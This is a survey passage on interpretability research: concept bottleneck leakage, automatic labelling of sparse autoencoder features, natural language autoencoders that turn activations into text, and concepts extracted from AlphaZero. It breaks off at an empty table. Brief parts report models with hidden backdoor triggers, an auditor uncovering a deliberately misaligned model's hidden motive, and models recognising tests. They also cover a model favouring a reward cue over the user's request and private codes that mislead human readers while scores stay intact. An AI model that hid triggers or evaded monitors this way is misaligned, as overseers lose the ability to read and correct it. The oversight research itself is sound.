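They built one such model to grade arthritis from 36,369 knee X-ray records, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Another identified 200 species of birds from 11,788 photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour. A radiologist who thinks the model has mistaken a smudge for a bone spur can change the bone spur value and see whether the grade changes. This is close to the explanation the engineer wants, because it shows her what the system would do in a slightly different case.

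The researchers trained the two stages in three ways and compared the results with an ordinary network. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| How the model was trained | Birds misidentified | Error in arthritis grade |
|---|---|---|
| Stages separately, the second on true concept values | 24.0% | 0.435 |
| First stage, then the second on its estimates | 24.3% | 0.418 |
| Both stages together | 19.9% | 0.418 |
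| Ordinary network without named concepts | 17.5% | 0.441 |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy in grading knees. This is encouraging, but it was the easier case, because radiologists assign the grade using the same concepts and the network had to reproduce their judgement. A superhuman system may perform well precisely because it uses something other than the concepts people use.

On birds, the bottleneck made the model worse. A fixed list of concepts limits accuracy because the second stage must give the same answer to any two inputs with the same concept values, even if the right answers differ. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) gives a small example. Three independent facts are each true half the time, and the answer is yes if at least two of them are true. Suppose the concept list includes only two of the facts. When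 those two agree, which happens half the time, they determine the answer. When they disagree, the answer depends on the missing fact, and the model can only guess. It will therefore be right at most 75% of the time, however large the network is.

### Information that leaks through the concepts

Mahinpei and colleagues then trained a bottleneck model on the two facts. They measured performance by the chance that a random "yes" case gets a higher score than a random "no" case. A network that received the true values of the two facts reached 0.875, the best possible from those facts alone, but the bottleneck model reached 0.999.

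The extra information came through the concept scores, which are decimals rather than yes-or-no values. Researchers call this leakage. A score of 0.95 might mean that both the first fact and the missing one are true, while 0.85 might mean that only the first is true. A reader would take both scores to mean "probably true", but the second stage can use the difference to infer the missing fact. In the trained model, each of the two concept scores predicted the missing fact with a score of about 0.75, where 0.5 would be chance.

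Training the stages separately doesn't prevent it. In another experiment, the two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and the task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones. The researchers removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the true concept values were always "no" and could not help. The second stage should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time. A digit's score for "is a 4" depends on how much it looks like a 4, so the score still contains information about which digit it is. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even meaningless concepts, defined by random boundaries, carried useful information in this way. Rounding every score to yes or no reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it, because a moderate number of random yes-or-no concepts can also reveal a lot about the input.

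Leakage undermines the explanation the bottleneck was supposed to provide. If a model's score for "bone spur" also carries information about the patient's age, a doctor who reads "severe because of a bone spur" gets a plausible reason that may be false. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which replacing the concepts with random words gave similar accuracy. Leakage also casts doubt on the bird results in the table, where training both stages together recovered most of the lost accuracy. Koh and colleagues explain that such training may modify the concepts to improve the final answer, so some of the recovery could be leakage, though the error rates don't show how much.

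Newer work tries to measure the problem. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) defines a concept as leaking information about the task when its estimated value Ĉ carries more information about the answer Y than its true value C does, written I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y). *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) turns this into a score for each concept and adds a second score for the information each concept reveals about the others. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) tests for leakage more directly by shuffling the concept labels among the training pictures, so that the labels carry no information about the picture or the answer, and then retraining the model. If the model is still accurate, information must be getting through some other way. The paper's new model showed no sign of leakage, while an earlier model that learned its concepts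 without human labels leaked strongly.

### Adding the missing concepts

A possible remedy is to leave room in the bottleneck for concepts that nobody has named. Mahinpei and colleagues gave their model a third, unlabelled slot, hoping that it would learn the missing fact and keep that information out of the two named concepts. The slot didn't learn the fact consistently from one training run to the next, and it sometimes also picked up information about the named concepts.

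Other designs let some information bypass the bottleneck. This can restore accuracy, and *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* warns that confining a model to its bottleneck can greatly reduce accuracy. However, the bypass leaves part of each decision unexplained. It still has an advantage over a leak, because engineers know where it is. They can close it and measure how far accuracy falls, which gives a rough idea of how much the named concepts leave out.

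De Santis and colleagues take the concepts from a trained network instead of from a list. They train an ordinary image network and extract recurring patterns from its activations. For each pattern, they show the language model GPT-4.1 ten pictures that strongly activate the pattern and ten that don't, and ask it for a short name. A model then marks which of up to 1,000 pictures contain the named concept, and the researchers train a new bottleneck on those marks. The resulting models were more accurate than earlier bottlenecks that used equally few concepts per decision.

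De Santis and colleagues decided against using the extracted patterns themselves as the bottleneck because a pattern's name is only a hypothesis about what the pattern does, and is hard to confirm. This choice makes the final model easier to trust, but it also changes what the model explains. If GPT-4.1 described a useful pattern in the original network badly, the new bottleneck learns something closer to the description and may lose whatever the description left out.

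### Labels written by a language model

Most labelling of language models now works in a similar way. Single units in these networks often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a tool that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. If x is the activation, the tool calculates

f = ReLU(Wx + b),

where W and b are learned numbers and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each number in f says how active one feature is. A second set of weights then rebuilds x from f. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and also penalises using many features at once, so usually fewer than 1% are active on any input.

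Human concepts first enter this process when a language model, the explainer, reads passages of text on which a feature is active and writes a short description of what the passages have in common. If a feature is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", the description might be "mathematics". If it is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", the description might be "spelling mistakes". The explainer doesn't have to choose from a list, which is a great improvement on 1,197 fixed labels, but it still writes the sort of phrase that people write.

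To score the description, another language model then reads new passages and uses only the description to predict where the feature will be active. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic used the correlation between predicted and actual activity as the score. In many later methods, the model instead answers yes or no for each passage, and the score is based on the number of correct answers.

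These scores are less informative than they look. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three interpretability researchers check descriptions of 16,384 features from Google's language model Gemma 2 9B. By their estimates, 45% to 51% of the features had good descriptions. Another 43% to 46% were "noisy", meaning the experts could see no pattern in the passages. In most of the other failures, there was a pattern but the explainers had missed it.

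Those percentages are rough. Each expert gave a final label to only about 100 features by hand, and a classifier extended these judgements to the rest. The experts' own labels scored 0.60 to 0.65 for agreement with a reference set that one of the authors prepared, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the classifier's labels scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The more solid finding comes from the 233 features in the reference set, where a rule that relied on automatic scores counted 58% of the noisy features as well explained.

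A description can also be true of a feature without distinguishing it from others. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features that experts had described by hand and found only 235 different descriptions. The experts used "plural nouns" for 101 features in 18 different layers of two language models, although they noted that some of these features responded more to algebra and others to scientific writing. On average, someone trying to identify a feature from its description would be about as uncertain as if they were choosing among seven equally likely features.

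The usual score can't detect this, because it depends only on the description and on where the feature is active, so two features that share both must get the same score. McCann proposes a harder test. It gives a language model two passages, one that activates the feature but not a similar one and one that does the reverse, and the model must use the description to pick the passage that belongs to the feature. With the description "plural nouns", the model would do no better than chance if the description fits both features equally well.

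McCann also lists earlier criticisms, two of them serious. Features taken from a language model with random, untrained weights have scored about as well as features from a trained one, so a good score isn't evidence that the network learned the concept. And a description that predicts when a feature is active may not predict what happens when someone changes the feature. The second criticism matters most for explaining a decision, because a feature that responds to falling temperatures may have had no effect on the decision about the chiller.

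Most tests of a description also use the same kind of text that produced it. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) examines whether descriptions still hold when the same content appears in another language or script. It cites a finding that writing a language in the Latin alphabet instead of its own activates a largely different set of features. A feature described as "kinship" might therefore respond to kinship only in Cyrillic text.

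### Almost the first letter

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, tested how closely features match an unambiguous concept, the first letter of a word. They used 36 sparse autoencoders for the language model Gemma 2 2B and 168,964 words and word fragments. For each pair of letter and autoencoder (936 in all), they took the most specific feature that was active on at least 70% of the words and fragments beginning with that letter. They counted the feature as a match if at least 70% of the words and fragments that activated it began with the letter.

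Only 5% of the pairs passed even this lenient test, and no feature matched a letter exactly. In 55% of the pairs, the feature was active on nearly all the fragments beginning with the letter, but typically on 2.7 times as many fragments in total. The feature for *b*, for example, was also active on "getBean" and "listBox". The researchers' best description of these features is "the letter near the start", but even their most careful descriptions fitted only moderately well.

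An ordinary check would have missed the difference, because a rule that is much too broad makes few mistakes on a sample with equal numbers of fragments of each type. One rule for *b* scored 0.93 out of 1 on such a sample, but 0.55 on the whole vocabulary. The same problem appeared with features chosen at random. A language model found a rule for 79% of them, but only 26% of all these features had a rule that passed a test on new fragments.

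A simple classifier that read the full activation identified the first letter 95.8% of the time, so the network did represent this information, but the autoencoders had divided it up differently from the alphabet. The most useful lesson of the study is that the way a tool divides up a network's activations can differ from what the network represents.

Sometimes a clear concept appears only where two features overlap. In one experiment, one feature was active on forms of the word "add" and another on verbs for arranging and sorting. The fragments that activated both were mostly verbs for adding, inserting and deleting, and a short rule described them very well. Out of 120 pairs of features that were often active together, a short rule could describe the overlap well in 31%. Six overlaps had no pattern that anyone could describe. The experiment used isolated fragments, so it could only find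 concepts about spelling and single words, but it suggests that one label per feature is sometimes the wrong format.

### Evidence of a missing concept

If a network uses a concept that people lack, there may be signs of it among the concepts they do have. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a traveller who believes the Earth is flat and navigates by the distances to the North and South Poles. On the surface, getting closer to one pole means getting farther from the other, but diving into the ocean brings the traveller closer to both. The two concepts seem to contradict each other until the traveller learns about depth.

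The researchers turn this into a test for contradictions. Let s(a, b) be positive if two concepts tend to push the network's prediction the same way, and negative if they push it in opposite ways. A hidden direction j "frustrates" two known concepts r and l when

sign of s(r, l) ≠ sign of s(r, j) × s(l, j).

For the traveller, the distances to the two poles are negatively related to each other. Each distance is also negatively related to depth. Multiplying those two negative signs gives a positive sign, which conflicts with the negative relation between the distances.

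Researchers simulated a flat world and a round one 50 times each and used a sparse autoencoder to look for hidden directions. Their measure of frustration was reliably higher in the round world, as expected. A standard comparison of directions, which ignored their effect on the prediction, could not distinguish the two worlds. In further experiments with language and images, adding the frustrating concept to a bottleneck model changed how the model represented its existing concepts.

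This is a promising way to find gaps in a human list without having to guess what is missing. But Parisini and colleagues already knew that depth was the hidden concept in their simulation. In the cooling plant, the same test might show that "warm outside" and "high demand" conflict in a way that some hidden direction could resolve. The engineer would still have to work out what that unnamed direction meant.

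### When no label fits

A feature may resist description for several reasons. It may be noise, a by-product of the tool that has no stable meaning. It may be a mixture of concepts that are each familiar. It may be close to a familiar concept but broader or narrower, like the letter features. Or it may be a concept that people don't have. Researchers can't tell which of these is true just from failing to find a label.

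People sometimes overlook a familiar pattern. In the DECODE study by Kim and colleagues, one expert rejected the description "missing" for a feature because few of the passages seemed to fit. The expert accepted it after noticing that the passages expressed the idea in other words, such as "citation omitted". Zhang and colleagues cite Nick Cammarata's more general argument that units which seem to respond to unrelated things often detect a single coherent pattern. On that view, people may call a unit a mixture mainly because they lack a word for the pattern it detects.

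A computation may also be hard to describe in words but easy to convey in another form. Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, used a language model to describe what excites and suppresses individual cells in the visual cortex of monkeys. They generated new pictures from each description and predicted the cell's response with a computer model. For over 96% of the cells, the pictures produced a stronger predicted response than 95% of natural images. Descriptions of what suppresses a cell worked for nearly 98% of cells in V4, a middle stage of visual processing, but for only 56% of cells in V1, the earliest stage in the cortex.

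Lad and colleagues suggest that language may not be well suited to such basic visual patterns. Yet neuroscientists describe V1 better than any other area, using a short formula, the Gabor function, that gives the angle and spacing of the stripes a cell responds to. So a feature can have a short explanation even if no phrase describes it well. An engineer might likewise understand a controller's feature from a graph or an equation when a sentence can't explain it.

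The problem may also lie in the tool. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a search for a clean feature can fail even when the network uses a meaningful concept, because the researcher chose the wrong layer, too small a list of features or unsuitable data. McCann cites findings that nearly identical training procedures produce different sets of features, so any one list seems rather accidental. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, reviewed 138 studies and found that their aims and methods differ too much to say easily how well the tool works overall. The figures of 5% for letters and roughly 45% for noisy features therefore may not hold for language models in general.

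Researchers would have better evidence for a new concept if they tried to rule out the alternatives. If a feature reappears when they train the autoencoder again, it is less likely to be noise. If changing the feature alters the network's decisions in a consistent way, the network is using it. If people can learn from examples to predict when the feature will be active, as chess players have tried to do with concepts from AlphaZero, they have understood something even if they haven't yet agreed on a name for it.

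Dozens of features may be active when the controller switches off the chiller, and even if every one has an accurate label, the engineer can't tell from the labels how the features combined. This is one reason researchers have begun to train language models to describe a whole activation in ordinary sentences.

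## Can a language model translate a network's internal states into words?

In May 2026, Anthropic published a method for translating a language model's internal states into words, called the natural language autoencoder (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and then rebuilds the input from it. In a sparse autoencoder, the code is a list of active features, which someone still has to label. A natural language autoencoder uses a passage of English instead, so people can read the code directly.

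### A round trip through English

The method starts with a language model that is reading some text. Researchers choose one layer, often about two thirds of the way through the network, and record its activation h at one word. Two modified copies of the same language model then process h:

1. The verbalizer receives a fixed instruction to describe a vector, with h in the place where the numbers for a word would normally go. It writes a description z, a few short paragraphs long.
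2. The reconstructor receives z but not h. It outputs a list of numbers, R(z), as its estimate of h.

Training adjusts both networks to reduce

L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²,

the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. The reconstructor learns from each error directly. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement. It writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training makes it more likely to write the kind that led to the closest match.

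To see how good L is, researchers compare it with the error they would get by ignoring the description and always guessing the average activation, h̄. The fraction of variance explained is

FVE = 1 − L / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²).

Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and they are equally common. Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and the squared distance from each activation to the average is 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5. If the reconstructor outputs (0.7, 0.3) for the first and (0.3, 0.7) for the second, each squared error is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. The FVE is then 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64. Always guessing the average would score 0, and perfect reconstruction would score 1.

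Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call z an explanation, but "description" is a safer word because z can help rebuild an activation without explaining why the network does anything.

### What keeps the text readable

L does not require z to be true, or even to be English. The two networks could converge on a code that people can't understand, and in some early experiments the text did become garbled while the FVE rose.

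The researchers prevent this mainly with a warm start. They had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, read snippets of text and summarize what a language model must be "thinking about" where each snippet ends. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to do the reverse. This alone gave an FVE of about 0.3 to 0.4. The main training then penalized the verbalizer for drifting from the style it had learned. The FVE reached 0.6 to 0.8, and the text stayed in English, though the writing got worse.

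The descriptions therefore began as one language model's guesses about another, which is uncomfortably close to training a network on operators' guesses about the cooling controller. Unlike the Frogger method, the main training uses the network's own activations as its target. The meaning of the English also seems to carry most of the information, because the FVE fell only slightly when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French.

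### The missing 20 to 40%

The unexplained part of a network's internal states may reflect limits of the method rather than limits of English. Each description has fewer than 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may be too few. Training may also have stopped too early, since the FVE kept growing with the logarithm of the number of training steps. But some content may be hard to put into words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues mention models with a hidden trigger for bad behaviour, which may be unable to name the trigger even when other tools can detect it.

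The figure alone isn't enough to tell which of these is right. Researchers could allow longer descriptions, or train for longer, and see where the FVE levels off. They could also replace English with another medium. *Pixel Auto-Encoder* (2026) passes a language model's activations through small pictures, and carefully comparing the two media might show how much of the loss is due to language.

FVE weights each part of an activation by how much it varies, not by its effect on the network's decisions, so an FVE of 0.7 doesn't mean the text contains 70% of what matters. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, gave two language models multiple-choice questions with hints and worked out when a hint had caused the answer. A simple classifier could detect this from the activation, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint. Even a small unexplained remainder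 could therefore include the reason the engineer is looking for.

### From rabbit to mouse

In the method's best-known success, Claude Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it" by ending the second line with "a starving rabbit". The description of its activation at the line break mentioned a rabbit before the model had written any of the second line.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether this had anything to do with the rhyme. They edited the description so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". The reconstructor turned both versions into activations, and the researchers took the difference, Δ = R(edited) − R(original). They then changed the model's activation at the line break to

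h + α‖h‖ · Δ/‖Δ‖,

where α sets the strength of the push. With a strong enough push, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and often ended on "mouse" or "house". It worked about half the time, and some of the endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

This is better evidence than a label that only predicts when a feature will be active, because changing the description changed what the model did. But the edit contained the word "mouse", so the push may just have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward, and the model usually gave an even one. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and pushed the activation to match, the model gave more odd numbers. They warn that the model's behaviour in this test depended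 on small details of the set-up.

Descriptions can also suggest where to look for a fault. An early version of the same model sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian long before the answer began, as if the user's first language were Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired questions translated into English with answers left in the original language. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an AI auditor found the hidden motive of a deliberately misaligned model in 12% to 15% of attempts with access to the descriptions, and in less than 3% without them.

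### Invented details

The descriptions of the couplet also quoted phrases that weren't in the prompt, such as "Wearing my white jacket". Researchers call this confabulation. Anthropic advises looking for recurring themes rather than relying on single claims, and confirming anything important by another method.

In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) measured confabulation in descriptions from the autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models. A judge model split each description into claims and compared them with the text that the open model had read. The text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims. Yet when a judge saw only a description and ten possible continuations of the text, it chose the right continuation at least 96% of the time.

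In one example, the text gave the real name of someone called Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly conveyed that the passage was about a person's real name, but it gave the wrong names, "Kristopher Ellis" and "Tracy Ellzell".

Better reconstruction doesn't seem to reduce false claims. In Claude models, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly the same during training. When Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing faults increased as the FVE rose.

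*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) offers a reason. Dingeto changed 1,517 specific claims from one of the released autoencoders, one at a time, and the reconstruction got clearly worse for only about 2% of them. The true figure is probably higher, because the test misses some claims that matter. Still, paraphrasing a whole description did little harm, while hiding its content words ruined the reconstruction. The score seems to depend on the gist, so training does little to correct a wrong name.

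### Identifying a state without explaining it

These errors are about the text the model read, so anyone with the text can catch them. Claims about what the network is doing with the text are harder to check. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that even a perfect reconstruction score would not support such claims.

They imagine a description with two parts: the state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first part identifies the state and may be all the reconstructor needs to rebuild the activation. The second part is about what the state does. If someone replaced the second part with a claim that the model was estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only as far as the new words changed the rebuilt activation, whether or not the claim was true.

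Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some evidence that truth matters. Removing a true claim from a description damaged the reconstruction more than removing a false one. But removing a false claim related to the text also did more damage than removing an unrelated false one. Šekrst and Geld think this shows that the reconstruction depends on how close a claim is to the text's subject, and that removing true claims does more damage because they are usually the closest. They also point out that every claim in the test was about the text, so the result can't show whether claims about the network's processing are reliable.

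Denamganaï proves a more general version of the objection. Suppose a verbalizer swapped the words "rabbit" and "mouse" in everything it wrote, and its reconstructor swapped them back before rebuilding the activation. The text would mislead human readers, but every reconstruction score would stay the same, so no such score can guarantee that the words mean what a reader takes them to mean. This doesn't show that real autoencoders use private codes, and the French translations suggest that Anthropic's mostly don't. But codes can arise unintentionally, as they did in all five runs of the standard training in Dingeto's experiments with small artificial networks.

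Denamganaï also tested how much readers can learn from the descriptions in practice. For each of about 95 conversations, a language model wrote a true account and altered versions with one or two details changed. A judge then ranked the accounts using only the autoencoder's description. On a score like Mayne and colleagues', the judge reached 12% for one model and about 25% for the other, while a judge given the conversation itself reached at least 92%. The descriptions were much more useful for identifying which conversation the activation came from.

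The dispute matters most when nobody can look up the answer. Anthropic reports that descriptions of Claude's activations showed signs that the model recognised a test on 26% of the problems in a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1% of real conversations. When researchers made test prompts more realistic, such signs generally became less common, as one would expect. Šekrst and Geld reply that these results show only that some state distinguishes tests from ordinary use. A state that responds to artificial-looking prompts would behave the same way, whether or not it is a belief about being tested. They accept Anthropic's advice to confirm descriptions by other means, but note that such means are scarcest for the hidden beliefs and goals that the tool is supposed to find.

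### Better tests and better training

Their remedy is to test claims by intervention, much as the rabbit experiment did. A researcher edits the part of a description that claims to give the state's role. If the rebuilt activation doesn't change, the score gives no support for that claim, and she marks it as unverified. If it does change, she can add the difference between the two rebuilt activations to the network's state and see whether its behaviour changes as the claim predicts. This is the most convincing reply to the objection, because the network's behaviour can prove the description wrong.

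Dingeto changes the network under study instead of the verbalizer. Small classifiers added during the network's training predict chosen facts from its activations, and the training penalizes the network when they are wrong. In the artificial networks, new verbalizers then stated these facts correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. On a small real language model, 44% to 46% of the words in the descriptions were correct, compared with about 6% without the extra training. A separate classifier that read the activation directly was more reliable than the text. As with TCAV, someone has to think of the facts in advance. The method also shows only what an activation stores, and in Dingeto's test, changing the stored content barely affected what the network did.

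Lek and colleagues' method, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text and trains it to remove the noise. This rewards descriptions for information that standard training ignores. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. The description "east or west" rules out half the possibilities, but standard training doesn't reward it, because the average of the remaining two is still the centre and the reconstructor's best single guess doesn't improve. If the reconstructor also has a noisy copy that lies between north and east, the same description tells it that the activation points east. Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as informative as those from standard training and contained fewer unsupported claims, but most of their claims were still unsupported.

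| Language model | Unsupported claims, Anthropic's release | Retrained by the standard method | Retrained with Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6% | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83.1% | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | none released | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, looked for tests closer to what auditors need. In one test, Qwen3-8B, a small language model, predicted the native language of people who had written essays in English. It was usually more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the essays. The network evidently represented information that it couldn't report when asked, and the descriptions contained that information.

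Results on all the tests improved over the first 100 rounds of training, but some then got worse while reconstruction continued to improve. For example, the descriptions became less likely to mention a plausible method for a mathematics problem that the model had solved without writing out its reasoning. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that training may replace useful information with details that help reconstruction more. A short final stage that rewarded true claims made the descriptions more accurate, but using this reward throughout training made them vague.

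Bazzani and Mossing also cite a finding by Karvonen and colleagues about predicting whether a change to a prompt would change the model's behaviour. Several methods that read activations, including natural language autoencoders, gave no advantage over reading the transcript. An explanation should help with this kind of prediction. The descriptions these methods produce are useful for generating hypotheses about a network, but so far there is little evidence that they explain its decisions in this sense.

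### Asking about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about an activation, such as "What language is this text in?". As Denamganaï describes it, researchers lightly retrain a copy of the model they want to study and add the activation to the copy's internal state at a marked place in the prompt. The copy learns from questions with known answers, such as questions about a hidden instruction or the words that came just before.

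An oracle would suit an engineer who wants to know one particular thing, but the question can suggest an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording questions shifted their oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. When asked why a model had given a certain answer about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle made up a story about memorable brand names. In Denamganaï's test with true and false accounts, an oracle's answer scored only 19%. Researchers can train oracles only on questions they already know how to answer, whereas an autoencoder can reveal something nobody thought to ask about.

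### Networks that have no language

The verbalizer's great advantage is that it starts as a copy of the network it reads, so it can already write English and uses nearly the same internal code. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) combined activations by arithmetic, in the style of "king − man + woman". The descriptions named the expected word (here, "queen") 80% to 87% of the time when the researchers used the activations at the words themselves. The autoencoders also worked on lightly retrained versions of the models they were made for.

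A copy of the cooling controller could output only settings for pumps, fans and valves, so to translate the controller's activations into words, the engineer would have to connect it to a separate language model and train the connection. To start the training, she would need initial descriptions from people or from a language model given the sensor logs. She would also need a reconstructor that turns text back into the controller's activations. She could then change "the air outside is about to cool" in a description, shift the controller's activation to match, and see in a simulation whether the controller left the chiller on.

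Researchers have connected language models to several kinds of network. *TExplain* (2023) and *DeViL* (2023) each used captioned pictures to train a small translator between an image network and a language model. But a caption describes what is in a picture, which may not be what the network used to classify it.

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) presents a method meant to isolate the features behind a classifier's decision and describe them in words. The method finds the six units or features that contributed most to the decision and generates a picture that strongly activates them. It then uses CLIP, a network that relates pictures to text, to choose the closest phrases from a list of 130. For a photograph that a classifier had labelled "cat", an earlier method produced "cushions", while this one produced "whisker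 spots".

This method could in principle work for a network that reads medical scans. It would need a counterpart to CLIP trained on scans and reports, and a list of phrases that radiologists use. But the list would leave out patterns that no radiologist had named.

*Can neurons speak?* (2026) attempts a similar translation for a living brain. It converts recordings of an animal's neurons into the format a language model uses for images, and the model then describes what the animal is looking at. The training target is the picture on the screen, so the text describes the scene and leaves out whatever else the neurons were doing.

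The chess program QUEEN is closest to what the engineer needs, because Leela, like her controller, has no language. Bhaskar and colleagues at first trained only the connection between Leela and the language model, leaving both unchanged. A program generated questions, such as which pieces would attack a certain square after a given move, and checked the answers. The engineer could do much the same with sensor logs and a simulator of the plant, asking whether a condenser had warmed in the past hour or what would happen to room temperatures without the third chiller.

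The connection would then learn to report the things she had asked about, but not an unfamiliar pattern across forty sensors. None of these systems turns its text back into an activation, so their training wouldn't penalise leaving the pattern out. Adding a reconstructor to do this would penalise the omission, but the text would still need some way to refer to a pattern that has no name.

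## Do machines have concepts that people lack, and can people learn them?

The best evidence that a network can contain useful concepts people lack comes from Schut and colleagues' study of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing only against itself. The researchers extracted candidate concepts from its network, discarded those that seemed useless or familiar, and tried to teach some of the rest to four of the world's best players.

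### Extracting concepts from AlphaZero

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move, along with an estimate of who will win. The search uses these numbers to explore possible continuations and chooses the most promising one. It also leaves a record of the continuations it rejected.

Schut and colleagues assumed that AlphaZero chooses one line of play over another because of some concept, and that this concept corresponds to a direction in the network's activations. Let z⁺ₜ be the activation at step t of the chosen line and z⁻ₜ the activation at the same step of a rejected line. They looked for a vector v such that

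v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Many vectors may meet this condition. The researchers took the one whose entries have the smallest total size, which leaves most entries at zero and keeps the concept simple. (A vector of zeros meets the condition trivially, so something has to rule it out.)

Suppose an activation has three numbers. The chosen line gives (5, 2, 1) and then (6, 1, 3), while the rejected line gives (3, 2, 4) and then (2, 3, 3). The vector (1, 0, 0) picks out the first number, which is higher in the chosen line at both steps (5 against 3, then 6 against 2), so it passes. The vector (0, 0, 1) picks out the third number and fails at the first step, because the chosen line's 1 is less than the rejected line's 4.

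The researchers reversed the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. They also compared the chosen line with rejected lines that branched off at several points, which makes it harder for a meaningless vector to pass. They ignored pairs of lines that AlphaZero rated about equally, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary.

This method has an advantage over TCAV because nobody has to think of the concept first and collect examples of it. To check that it worked, the researchers tried a version of it on concepts that people had already labelled. The vectors for strategic themes satisfied the condition in 92% of new comparisons. Pushing the network's activation along one of these vectors also helped it solve puzzles on that theme, so the network seems to use them. This second test is good evidence for the method in general, though it used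 human themes rather than newly discovered concepts.

### Keeping what is teachable and new

The researchers searched only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, one clearly stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. This gave them concepts that AlphaZero had learned late in training. Many of these concepts were still likely to be familiar to people, or to apply to only one position.

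They therefore tested whether each concept could help another player. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. For the concepts they plotted, the student learned as much from 50 rounds of training on a small set of examples as from 10,000 to 100,000 rounds of ordinary self-play. Training on random positions from AlphaZero's games helped much less.

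To look for signs of novelty, the researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games through the network. They then compared the ranks of the two sets of activations. The rank of a set is the number of independent patterns needed to build all the activations in it. For example, the activations (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (1, 1, 0) have rank 2, because the third is the sum of the other two. At layer 19, the activations from AlphaZero's games had rank 8,269 and those from human games had rank 7,857. The unprocessed positions had almost the same rank (728 and 730), so the gap at layer 19 was not simply due to AlphaZero's games being more varied.

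This difference of about 5% hints only indirectly at concepts that people lack. Both figures describe AlphaZero's network, and fewer of its patterns appear when it processes human games. But a grandmaster may understand an idea and have good reasons not to play it. Rank also counts weak and strong patterns equally.

The researchers then gave each remaining concept a novelty score. They tried to rebuild its vector v from k basic patterns found in human games (h₁ to hₖ) and again from k patterns found in AlphaZero's games (a₁ to aₖ):

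novelty = smallest ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − smallest ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖².

βᵢ and γᵢ are the weights that give the best fit. A positive score means AlphaZero's patterns describe the concept better. The researchers kept a concept only if its score was positive for every k they tried, which removed 27.1% of the concepts left after the first filter. Out of 1,000 candidates, about 24 would pass the first filter and 17 or 18 would pass both.

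### Four grandmasters

The players were Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave, all world champions in some form of chess. Each tried to find the best move in four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's move and part of its calculations. Finally, they tried new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. The researchers did not report which scores belonged to which player.

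| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Extra puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
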